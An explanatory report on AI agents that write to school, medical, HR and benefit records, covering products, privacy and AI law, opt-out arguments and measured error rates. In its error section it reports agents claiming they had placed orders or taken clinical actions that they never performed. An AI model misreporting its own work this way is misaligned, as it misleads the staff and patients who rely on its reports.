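According to the available descriptions, none of these products signs a note or places a drug order by itself. That may change in 2027. Deans (2026) reported in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its software that year through the Model Context Protocol. Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with other developers, did not specify which clinical and administrative functions Epic would open to them. An agent can order a drug through the protocol only if Epic exposes a function for it.

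Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health argued at the same event that the protocol would inherit Epic's existing limits on outside software. Developers would then still have a reason to build agents that click through the screens, since these can sometimes reach more functions. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, replied that direct connections are faster and cheaper where they exist. If Keeler is right, a narrow set of official functions could push some developers towards screen-clicking agents, which are the hardest to control.

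Epic's Connectors, launched in October, let its agents perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Epic is also exploring agents for routine visits, according to Diaz (2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*).

### HR departments

In its spring 2026 release, Workday announced several agents that work with personnel data. The Talent Management Agent, in early access, drafts performance reviews for managers from "real-time contribution signals", a term Workday does not define in the announcement. The agent has little formal authority, since it only gives the manager a draft, but it may have quite a lot of influence. A busy manager with twelve reviews to write will probably keep most of the wording, and reviews can count when an employer decides whom to lay off.

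The Payroll Agent looks for missing data, manages updates to the minimum wage and answers questions. It is hard to place on the scale because Workday doesn't specify what managing a wage update involves. The agent could list the workers below the new minimum for a payroll officer, or it could change their pay rates itself. A mistake in changing the rates would affect everyone on the old minimum at the next payday.

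Workday's Self-Service Agent answers questions and completes everyday HR tasks, and employees can also reach it through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Either way, the change takes place in Workday under the employer's existing approvals, permissions and rules, according to ERP Today's *Workday Is Testing How Much Enterprise AI Should Be Allowed to Do*. How much the agent can change without human approval therefore depends on the employer. If an HR officer must approve a new job title, the agent's request waits for that officer, but if a manager can make the change alone, the agent may be able to save it at once.

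An employee who asks this agent for a day's leave is changing their own record and will probably check the dates. A manager who asks it to change a team member's details has less reason to check them, and approval rules written for forms people filled in by hand may not require anyone else to review the change.

Workday also sells an Agent System of Record, which is a register for managing agents, not a database about employees. ERP Today argues that each agent needs an owner, permissions, monitoring and a record of its activity, and that customers must decide which agents may only recommend, which may act after approval and which may complete low-risk tasks automatically. The register helps customers keep track of those decisions.

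Workday expects to offer its Personnel Action Request Agent to US government customers in 2027. Federal personnel actions include hiring, promotions, pay changes and separations, and Workday says routine ones can take 22 to 45 days. The agent could reportedly cut that time by up to 60%, or from 45 days to 18. ERP Today notes that agencies will need to know what the agent changed, which policy it applied and who approved the action. Those details could decide a case when workers sue over wrong ratings in their files, as workers at HHS recently did.

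### Benefit offices

Most of the 2026 projects in US benefit offices concern SNAP, the federal programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. States run it and decide who qualifies. A 2025 law makes them pay part of the cost based on their payment error rate, which measures how accurately they set benefits. A rate above 6% can lead to corrective action and financial penalties, according to StateScoop's *Code For America partners with Anthropic on AI tools for SNAP caseworkers* (2026).

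Michigan has responded with an AI case reader built on Google's Vertex AI platform. It checks each case line by line before the state pays and flags discrepancies for staff, but it appears not to edit the records. Officials say that staff remain responsible for every decision (Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*). Staff could review only a small number of cases by hand, and David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the tool would let the department scan them all.

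A less advanced Michigan tool does write to the case file. It uses optical character recognition, which turns an image of a document into text, to read papers such as pay stubs and enter the data, which people can check afterwards. The department says it has used such tools for several years. They are not AI agents in the sense used here, but they can affect a decision even when a caseworker makes it. If the tool reads a monthly wage of $1,200 as $7,200 and nobody corrects it, the caseworker will use the wrong income to decide whether the household qualifies.

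The payment error rate does not count wrongly rejecting an applicant as an error, according to the Brookings Institution, cited by Michigan Advance. A state that uses the AI case reader only to lower this rate therefore gains nothing from finding households it should have accepted. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, wants to know how well the state tested the tool, and says agency officials must remain accountable for it. Michigan has reason to be careful because an earlier automated system wrongly accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud.

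In May 2026, the nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic announced a more limited tool, the SNAP Policy Navigator, which uses Anthropic's model Claude. It answers a caseworker's questions about the rules, such as how a change in a client's income might affect benefits, and cites the policy it relies on. Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) quotes Jana Rhyu of Code for America as saying that the caseworker gets "clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility". The tool has no described role in editing the case file. The partners also plan tools to review eligibility documents and draft letters to recipients. Reviewing documents would bring Claude closer to the facts in the file, and the important design choice will be whether it only comments on them or fills in fields.

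Other state projects are at an earlier stage or deal with applicants directly. Florida's lawmakers included an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility in the 2027 budget, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim, and some states have chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Applicants using such a tool can at least see how it has interpreted their input. None of these descriptions mentions an agent that edits existing cases for caseworkers. Amanda Renteria, head of Code for America, told Axios that states should try such programmes in small counties first and watch for sudden drops in eligibility, which might be the first sign of a fault.

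### Where the vendors draw the line

The table places the main products by what their documentation, or the most specific account of them, supports.

| Product or deployment | Level | Does it touch the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan case reader | Read only | No, it flags discrepancies |
| SNAP Policy Navigator | Read only | No |
| Epic Ergo Visit | Read only | No, it summarises |
| Advocate pharmacy agent, ECU agents | Read only | Only if staff save the summaries |
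| Workday Talent Management Agent | Draft | Yes, once a manager files the review |
| Epic AI Charting, Oracle Clinical AI Agent | Draft and propose | Yes, after the clinician approves |
| Heidi II | Draft | Yes, after the clinician signs off |
| Canvas Grading Assistance | Propose | Yes, rubric scores |
| IgniteAI Agent | Propose | Yes, but not grades |
| Workday Self-Service Agent | Propose, or write and report | Yes, under the employer's own rules |
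| canvas-mcp, canvas-lms-mcp | Write and report | Yes, including grades |
| Advocate scheduling agents | Unclear | Yes, appointments and messages |
| Workday Payroll Agent | Unclear | Possibly pay rates |

The limits on agents differ by sector. Instructure bars its agent from changing grades. Chart vendors require the clinician to sign each entry, on the grounds that the clinician is responsible for it. At Workday, each customer's approval rules determine what agents may change. In the benefit projects, only the caseworker decides eligibility.

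Each of these limits leaves a gap. A due date can affect a grade, an appointment needs no signature, an employer's rules may require no approval, and an eligibility decision can be wrong if the income it uses is wrong. A ban on editing a field is the easiest limit to test, because anyone with a practice course can ask the agent to change a mark. A rule that a person makes the final decision is much harder to test, because it depends on how carefully that person checks.

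The vendors mostly cite responsibility and trust, but they also have commercial reasons. In a survey of 1,125 people that Instructure released, between 88% and 94% were sceptical of using AI for high-stakes grading or academic decisions (ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026)). A company with such customers has little to gain from an agent that edits grades, so the ban could disappear if opinion changes. Some institutions are stricter than the vendor. Boise State University offered neither the IgniteAI Agent nor Grading Assistance as of June (Boise State University's *Canvas AI Features (Ignite AI)* (2026)), and according to its *Canvas IgniteAI*, Stevens Institute of Technology chose the cheapest Canvas tier, which includes neither.

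Schools have the best independent documentation. Universities publish their settings and policies, and the connectors' developers list every tool by name, so an outsider can see that one tool writes grades. In benefits, public officials have to answer to legislators and reporters, although Michigan's department took two days to reply to Michigan Advance and named the Google platform only later. Accounts of the clinical tools rely mostly on vendors and on hospitals that chose to present their projects. HR is the least transparent, because private employers rarely publish their approval rules and ERP Today works largely from Workday's announcements. None of the accounts from these four sectors gives the number of entries that agents have proposed or written, or how often staff changed or rejected them.

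## What the law lets an institution change without consent

Records laws let institutions use files for their ordinary work without consent, so a teacher can enter students' marks and a nurse can record a patient's blood pressure without asking permission. Legislators wrote most of these rules with human staff in mind, and some fit AI agents better than others.

### School officials

FERPA generally forbids schools to disclose a student's records without written consent from a parent, or from the student once they turn 18 or go to college. The main exception, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), covers disclosure to school officials who the school judges have "legitimate educational interests" in the records. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?* lists teachers, principals, registrars, counselors, attorneys and clerical staff, among others. These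 are all human jobs, so an AI agent is unlikely to qualify as a school official, but the company that supplies it can.

The revision in the Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) extended the exception to contractors and other outside parties. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) sets three conditions for them:

1. The outside party performs a service for which the school would otherwise use employees. Entering marks clearly qualifies.
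2. The school has direct control over how the party uses and maintains the records.
3. The party obeys FERPA's limits on using the records and passing them on.

Direct control is the hardest condition to meet. A school that buys an agent can write the necessary limits into the contract, but a teacher who connects a personal chatbot subscription to the gradebook has no such contract. Disclosing student records this way probably violates FERPA, even if every mark is correct.

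The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* defends the exception as legally sound if schools implement it properly. It compares the vendor to the company that runs a bank's website, which customers in practice treat as the bank. The comparison works for access to data but less well for agents, because a bank's website displays a balance the bank has calculated, while an agent may choose the value it enters.

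FERPA does little to restrict who may edit a record, because its consent rule applies to disclosure. If a school runs an agent's model on its own servers, arguably no outside party receives the records, and the agent could change every grade in a year group without breaching that rule. The 2008 revision does limit officials to records in which they have a legitimate interest. That limit should also apply to delegated access, since an agent using a registrar's permissions to fix one transcript has no good reason to open the others.

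### Treatment, payment and operations

HIPAA lets hospitals and insurers use health information for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without the patient's consent. Operations include quality reviews, staff training, audits and general administration. This exception applies to agents more easily than FERPA's does, because an agent that drafts a visit note helps with treatment and one that proposes a billing code helps with payment.

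The first version of HIPAA's Privacy Rule, from December 2000, would have required most care providers to get patients' consent before using their health information, even for treatment. The health department dropped the requirement in 2002, before providers had to comply. One objection was that a pharmacist could not have started filling a prescription that a doctor had phoned in for a new customer until the customer had signed a consent form.

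A vendor that handles patient data for a hospital is a "business associate" and needs a contract with the hospital. The contract must list the permitted uses, require safeguards and, with narrow exceptions, forbid anything the hospital could not lawfully do itself. Like the teacher's chatbot, a doctor's personal account is not covered by such a contract.

HIPAA's Security Rule comes closer to regulating who can change a record. Hospitals must give access to electronic records only to "persons or software programs" with access rights, and must protect those records from "improper alteration or destruction". But the rule defines integrity as the absence of unauthorized changes. If an agent with valid access adds heart disease to a healthy man's chart, the change is authorized, so it does not violate integrity under that definition.

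### Need to know and fairness

The Privacy Act forbids a US federal agency to disclose a person's record without written consent, with some exceptions. One covers the agency's own officers and employees who need the record to do their jobs. If an agent uses access delegated by a caseworker, the caseworker is the one who needs the record, and the agent is arguably just a tool. The exception fits an outside company's unattended agent less well, because no employee has opened the file. The agency might then rely on the "routine use" exception, which allows disclosures compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the data, if it published that use beforehand. The act also applies to contractors that operate a system of records for an agency.

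The duty of accuracy is more useful to the record subject. When an agency uses records to make a decision about someone, it must keep them as accurate, relevant, timely and complete as is "reasonably necessary to assure fairness to the individual". The dismissed health workers' case over their performance ratings depends on this duty. The duty applies no matter who made the entry, and it requires more care with a rating that may lead to someone's dismissal than with an office phone number.

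The word "reasonably" is open to dispute. Suppose an agent gets 2% of entries wrong and clerks get 3% wrong. The agency could argue that using the agent is reasonable because it reduces errors. An employee with a wrong rating could answer that fairness required someone to check the ratings before using them for layoffs, whether an agent or a clerk had entered them. The employee probably has the better argument, because the duty is to treat the individual fairly, not to perform well on average.

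The act also requires agencies to collect information directly from the person, as far as practicable, when that information might lead to an adverse decision about federal benefits. An agent that takes someone's income from three other databases because that is quicker than asking may therefore violate this requirement even if the income it records is correct.

Private employers in the United States can usually edit a personnel file without consent, because no general federal law requires it. California's consumer privacy law has covered employees' data since 2023, but it doesn't require consent for ordinary HR work either.

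### Legal bases in Europe

The GDPR works the other way round. An institution needs a legal basis for any processing of personal data, and the definition of processing expressly includes recording and altering data. Article 6 lists six bases, of which three do most of the work here:

- **Public task** covers what the law charges a body with doing, such as running a state school or assessing benefit claims.
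- **Legal obligation** covers records that a law requires, such as an employer's payroll tax data.
- **Contract** covers what an agreement with the person requires, such as paying an employee's wages.

Private employers can sometimes also rely on their legitimate interests. Health data need a further ground under Article 9, such as the provision of care by staff bound by professional secrecy.

All three bases require the processing to be necessary. A school has to record grades, but it doesn't have to use an agent, so a critic could say that sending the file to a vendor's model is unnecessary. The institution's best answer is *Huber v Germany* (2008), in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a central register of foreign residents could be necessary if it helped authorities apply residence law more effectively. Efficiency can therefore help show necessity, but it doesn't justify all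 processing. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after a school used facial recognition to take the attendance of 22 students, even though it could have done so in less intrusive ways. An agent that reads one form and updates one field is much easier to defend than one that searches a whole file.

The Swedish school had obtained consent, but the authority held that it was invalid because the students depended on the school. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and according to its preamble, institutions should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance between them and the person, particularly if the institution is a public authority. European regulators take a similar view of consent given to employers. People must also be able to withdraw consent at any time, which would make it an impractical basis for running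 a payroll.

Once an institution has a legal basis, other articles of the GDPR limit how it uses the agent. Article 5 requires it to keep data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 28 governs processors, the outside companies that handle data for the institution. They must offer sufficient guarantees of compliance and follow documented instructions. The requirement to follow instructions is harder to apply to an agent that works out its own steps from a request such as "sort out this family's case". If a processor starts to decide what the data are for, it becomes responsible as a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever determines the purposes and means of processing.

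Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk, especially with new technology. An agent that edits health or benefit records on a large scale will usually need one. The institution must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives "where appropriate". For a school, this could mean asking the student council before switching the agent on. A later section covers Article 22, which restricts some fully automated decisions.

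### The kind of author

These laws share a gap because they base permission mainly on who receives the data and why, and seldom on who or what writes the entry. Suppose a nurse, an agent using the nurse's account and an agent working overnight each add a penicillin allergy to the same chart. HIPAA allows all three entries for treatment, and the GDPR could allow them on the same legal basis.

The gap mattered less when people wrote every record, because other rules covered the quality of their work. A nurse needs a licence, and a caseworker gets training and can lose the job for falsifying a file. An agent has no professional registration to lose, though its vendor may face contract penalties.

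SNAP is a partial exception because federal law does regulate who certifies households. The state staff who do this must be employed under a merit system, which means that states must hire them on ability instead of political connections. But the rule doesn't mention software that fills in the income figure those staff use.

### What the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including specified uses in education, employment and essential public benefits. The companies that provide high-risk systems and the institutions that deploy them have duties under the Act, including duties on accuracy, human oversight and logging. High-risk systems are legal, but their use of personal data still needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

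The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on a system's intended purpose. A vendor can't avoid the high-risk classification just by adding a human sign-off, so an agent that proposes a final grade is high-risk even if the teacher makes the decision. The guidelines are not binding, and according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

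The act exempts systems that do only minor work within a listed use. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, performs a preparatory task, improves work that a person has finished, or detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment. The table shows how the European Commission would apply the exemption.

| Area | High-risk | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Proposing grades that count towards a final evaluation | Averaging marks that already exist |
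| Employment | Generating appraisals that go straight into employee files | Compiling attendance reports from timekeeping entries |
| Public benefits | Flagging applications for possible fraud | Summarising medical reports, if the caseworker reviews the relevant information |

A chatbot that tells a caseworker an applicant's age is exempt, but one that gives legal answers tailored to the applicant's case is high-risk, because those answers materially influence the decision. General references to the law count as preparatory.

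The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or economic situation. An agent like Workday's, which drafts performance reviews from data on employees' contributions, would therefore almost certainly be high-risk.

Data entry is the most troubling case. The act's preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and copying a wage from a scanned pay stub into an income field fits that description. But the European Commission says that linked components, including those in agentic AI, count as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. A standalone document reader therefore has a fair claim to the exemption, while an agent that reads the stub, updates the case and recommends an amount does not. The household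 loses the same money if either misreads the wage. A single wrong discharge code ended Yvonne Spain Light's health cover, although the exemption is based on the idea that clerical work carries little risk.

Vendors decide for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the act, shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

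Advertising can also affect classification. If a vendor presents a tool as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. Instructure's claim that its agent "can do anything you can do in Canvas" could get the agent classified as high-risk in Europe, even though its documentation rules out changing grades.

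The list includes emergency triage and public decisions about who is eligible for healthcare, but not ordinary medical charting. Some clinical AI is also high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, but an agent that only writes up visits may not be high-risk on either ground. A tool of roughly this kind produced the London patient's false diabetes diagnosis.

### When the duties begin

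The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Omnibus was published on July 24 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026) and took effect three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

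If a vendor puts a system on the EU market before December 2, 2027, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The same applies to new copies of that system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, but those for private employers have no such deadline, so an HR agent on sale today could in theory stay exempt indefinitely. In practice, vendors often replace the language model inside an agent, so the exemption will depend largely on whether regulators consider that a significant change.

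The EU's AI Act is expected to take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Until then, record subjects in Europe have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Whether people should be able to refuse

Opponents of asking for consent where the law doesn't require it argue that the answer would mean little. A student who objects to the gradebook software can't easily move a half-finished degree, and a family that needs food benefits has only one agency to apply to. The European Commission describes benefit applicants as typically dependent on the authority and vulnerable in relation to it, and workers as having unequal bargaining power. Opponents say people in these positions will sign whatever form they get, and that the signature mainly helps the institution, which can point to it when an entry turns out to be wrong. They would rather the law impose duties that apply whether or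 not anyone has read a form, such as accuracy, narrow access and compensation.

The best reply is that the same dependence weakens the duties. Someone has to notice a breach and complain, and a person who is afraid to refuse a form may also be afraid to accuse the agency that pays their rent. A refusal also has value even if agreement does not, because someone who says no despite the pressure almost certainly means it.

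Supporters of an opt-out want institutions to honor that refusal. The institution would still keep the record and could change it without permission, but a human would have to enter the change. This looks feasible, since staff made all such entries by hand until recently. A flag on the file could make the system reject changes from agents' accounts, although it would not stop an agent that uses an employee's login.

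The law already gives people comparable rights. Under FERPA, parents can keep a child's details out of the school directory. HIPAA lets patients ask a hospital to restrict how it uses their information, though the hospital can usually refuse. Article 21 of the GDPR goes further by letting people object to processing that rests on a public task or legitimate interests, and the institution must then stop unless it has compelling grounds. The moral case for such rights is that people bear most of the harm from errors in their records and receive little of the time saved.

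An opt-out helps only those who hear about it, and they are probably not the people who need it most. It could also hurt those who use it. If the agent updates a case in a day and the remaining clerks take three weeks, refusing the agent may mean three weeks without money. Entries made by hand may also contain more errors. Some changes, such as a new grading scheme for a whole course, cannot leave one person out. And a clerk who copies a figure from an agent's summary formally complies with the opt-out, but the agent's work still enters the record.

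These objections show that an opt-out can't replace duties, because most people will stay with the default. They are weaker as objections to having both. A deadline for entries made by hand would deal with much of the delay, and the right to opt out could be limited to fields that can directly lead to adverse action, such as income, diagnoses, final grades and performance ratings. An agent could still correct other fields, such as the spelling of a street name.

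The cost would depend on how many people refuse. In an agency with 50,000 cases, a refusal rate of 2% would leave 1,000 cases for staff to update by hand, which is probably manageable. At 40%, staff would have to update 20,000, and the agency would have to keep much of its old workforce. The risk of a high refusal rate would give the agency a reason to earn people's trust in the agent, a reason it doesn't have when everyone signs the consent form.

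## How often agents make wrong entries, and how a wrong entry spreads

The GDPR and the Privacy Act both require reasonable accuracy, but neither sets a maximum error rate. Published error rates for AI software range from 6% of tasks to 97% of notes. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks researchers set and what they counted as an error.

### Five kinds of error

The main kinds of error are an entry about the wrong person, a wrong value, an invented entry, an omitted entry, and an action the agent reports but didn't take. A check that catches one kind can miss another. For example, comparing each entry with its source document will reveal a wrong value, but not a fact the agent left out.

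An entry in the wrong file harms two people, because the information wrongly appears in one person's record and is missing from the other's. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care* describes a test, built on real emergency department data, of whether agents would notice patient-identity errors while copying diagnosis codes from visit headers. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, says that recent work has found agents failing on patient identity without giving a warning.

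AI scribes can record the wrong dose or drug. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. In one consultation, the doctor specified up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. In another, the patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the medication list included nifedipine, a blood pressure drug.

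Scribes also invented entries to fill gaps. When a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies inaudibly, the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Agents that investigate cases have a similar weakness. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases, and every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed.

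Omissions are probably the hardest errors for a later reader to notice. In the scribe study, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the doctor's advice but not the diagnosis, so the next doctor would have to guess the reason for the advice.

When an agent reports something as done, people stop following up on it. The cardiology referral that an agent described but never created was typical. Liu and colleagues compared the failures of two leading models and found that this was the main way both failed when they had to place an order. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that some assistants for patients claimed to have taken clinical actions without calling any matching tool. A scribe with no tools can make the same error. One note recorded a heart tracing as done in the clinic that day, when the patient still had to arrange it with reception.

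### Scores on test records

Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. MedAgentBench has 300 tasks built from ten templates, and most take a single step, such as looking up a lab value or placing one order. In the early results from Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*, the best model completed about 70% of the tasks. By 2026, the best models completed more than 90%. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report 94.0% for their own medical model and 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

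PhysicianBench, the test of 100 longer medical tasks, gives a very different picture. The best of the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested in May 2026, GPT-5.5, completed 46%. Three models have scores on both tests:

| Model | MedAgentBench (short tasks) | PhysicianBench (long tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score of the three on short tasks and the lowest on long ones. An institution that chose an agent by its score on short tasks could easily pick the wrong one for complicated cases.

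A score of 46% means that the agent passed every checkpoint in 46% of the tasks, not that 54% of its entries were wrong. Tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average. An agent with an independent 89% chance of passing each one would complete only about 46% of the tasks (0.89 to the power of 6.7). Many failures were incomplete answers, such as a plan without a dose or a safety warning. Completely wrong conclusions were rare in the two models that Liu and colleagues examined most closely. But some mistakes contradicted the chart, as when Claude Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a type of stomach medicine that the chart listed.

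Newer models generally do better, though not always. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, November 2026) reports a rerun of PhysicianBench in which Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 61% and Gemini 4 Argon 59%. GPT-6 Astra completed 46%, the same as GPT-5.5 in May. Each model attempted each task only once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The 112 checkpoints for carrying out actions come closest to measuring an error rate for entries, because they test whether the agent created the right order. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 12 of them, or 10.7%, and the worst of the ten leading models failed 26.8%. These figures may miss some errors, because a grader that looks for the required orders can overlook an unnecessary extra one.

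Office casework seems to be harder still. *InclusionMed* also includes CHI-Bench, a set of 75 cases from US health administration, such as deciding whether an insurer should approve a treatment. The agent follows a handbook, updates the case's status and produces the required records or decisions. This resembles benefit work more than prescribing does. The best two models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in only 25.3% of runs. As with PhysicianBench, one missed requirement failed a case.

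### Repeated runs, bad connections and long lists

An agent that gets one case right for a caseworker may get the next identical one wrong. In the May tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 57% of tasks, but succeeded all three times on just 28%. If every attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 10% of tasks. So it was fairly dependable on some tasks, but a single success on the others could be luck.

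Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, compared the orders that models placed rather than their scores. They ran two models five times on each of 50 MedAgentBench tasks, with identical inputs. At a setting that allows more random variation, one model placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. It placed the order in only some runs on 26 tasks, and it changed a code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose between runs on 28.

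That result is alarming, but it is weak evidence about the agents that hospitals are likely to buy. Both models were very small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed them to run on a single consumer graphics card. The model with 43 inconsistent tasks passed 18% of its runs. Real changes in what a model ordered occurred only on tasks that it failed at least once. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that the rates don't generalise.

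The benchmark also never carries out an agent's changes. It checks that a request is readable and then reports success. When the researchers sent the same order to two addresses on the real server software, the software created the order at one address and rejected it at the other. The benchmark would have reported success for both, so an agent trained or tested this way cannot learn that an order failed.

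Agents can also make wrong entries when the systems they use fail. Suppose an agent orders a drug, the server saves the order, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the patient may have two orders. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested small models on faults like this, as well as temporary errors, outdated data and results for a different patient. On tasks that a model could solve without faults, the faults caused 32% to 68% of runs to fail. One model with a simple retry rule created duplicates in 51 of 60 cases where the confirmation was lost.

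MedGuard, a remedy for duplicate entries, compares the patient's entries before and after an uncertain change to decide whether to repeat it. It eliminated the duplicates in this test. But when the server was slow to show a saved entry, all four models tested with MedGuard failed in all 60 cases. For some models, MedGuard also increased forbidden changes or other violations in the record, even though more tasks succeeded overall. Institutions should therefore test an agent on their own system, including when that system is slow, rather than rely on a vendor's score from a perfect connection.

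Agents can also become less accurate when they are given many tasks at once. In Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, a single agent's accuracy at finding facts, extracting data and calculating doses fell from 73.1% with 5 tasks at once to 16.6% with 80. When a coordinating agent gave each task to a separate worker agent, accuracy fell less, from 90.6% to 65.3%. A teacher who asks for 80 grades in one request might therefore get much worse results than one who asks for them one at a time, even with the same model.

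### Errors in scribes' notes

Scribes have a narrower job than these agents, but people already use them widely. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province had approved 20 of them for doctors to buy. Supply Ontario, its procurement agency, had given every vendor the same two simulated conversations, and medical professionals assessed the notes. All 20 approved scribes made at least one kind of mistake:

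- Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one that the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about mental health in at least one conversation, and six did so in both.

These figures are shares of products, not of notes, so a scribe that gets one drug wrong in two difficult conversations may make errors at a far lower rate in a normal week. The test may also have understated errors, because vendors produced the notes themselves, unobserved, and could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. The auditor found no evidence that they did, but the test could not rule it out.

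The mistakes had little effect on approval because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario. A vendor could get zero for accuracy and still qualify. The approved vendors averaged 12 points out of 20.

Fox and colleagues tested three scribes on many more conversations, drawn from recorded British consultations with actors as patients, American encounters, and scenarios that the researchers wrote. One AI model searched each of the 565 resulting notes for errors. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute every important finding. At least one confirmed error remained in 177 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in practice might have supplied the patient's name and the date. Excluding invented identities and dates, the figure was 24.8%.

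The most common problems were with allergies and medication. Two of the scribes also recorded what patients said on the phone as findings from a physical examination, which nobody could have carried out. A later reader would give such findings more weight than the patient's own description.

Two clinicians checked small samples and upheld 32 of the 33 errors the review had confirmed. They also judged all 13 of the rejected findings they saw to be real errors, so the strict method probably missed many errors. To measure how much the method mattered, the researchers reviewed a fifth of the notes again. The AI reviewers flagged 28% of these notes when told to reject any arguable finding. One of the same models flagged 97% when told to keep any finding that a reasonable person would want corrected before filing. A hospital can therefore learn little from comparing two vendors' error rates unless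 both vendors used the same standard.

An error rate per sentence can look much lower than the error rate per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study, by researchers with ties to a vendor, in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one sentence with invented content.

### Fair comparisons with people

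People make plenty of mistakes in records too. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) compared an agent with specialists on 469 questions about the files of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The agent made errors on 12.2% of the questions, and the specialists disagreed with each other on 13.6%, but the agent's errors were more serious on average. Although this agent answered questions and did not edit the files, an agent that edits records can also match people's error rate and still do more damage.

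The evidence on notes is mixed. In one comparison cited by Fox and colleagues, a vendor found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. The doctors' high rate suggests that the reviewers counted many minor instances. In another comparison, thirty people who did not know who had written each note rated eleven AI scribes below human note-takers on every aspect of quality.

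Studies of wrong-person errors by staff often count only reported incidents. *Assessment of the Use of Patient Vital Sign Data for Preventing Misidentification* cites a study from the US veterans' health service in which 31% of reported misidentification incidents involved a procedure on the wrong patient. That is a share of reports, not of patients or of all mix-ups. Staff have a strong reason to report a wrong operation, while a misfiled blood test may go unnoticed, so the figure can't serve as a target for agents.

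Benefit offices have an official baseline in SNAP's national payment error rate, which was 10.93% in the 2024 fiscal year (9.26% overpayments and 1.67% underpayments). This rate isn't directly comparable to the 10.7% of orders that Claude Fable 5.1 got wrong, because it is a share of the money paid, not of entries or households. It also leaves out small errors and includes some that start with the household, such as when someone doesn't report a new job, which an agent would not fix even if it copied every document perfectly.

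None of the accuracy studies above tested grades, personnel files or food benefits, so their rates should not be applied to a school or a benefit office. An institution could run its own test on a few hundred closed cases with known answers. Staff would process each case once by hand and once with the agent, and reviewers would grade the results without knowing which method produced them. This would compare a caseworker alone with a caseworker using an agent, which is the choice the institution faces. An agent that is less accurate than the caseworker might still improve the results if the two make different mistakes and the caseworker notices the agent's.

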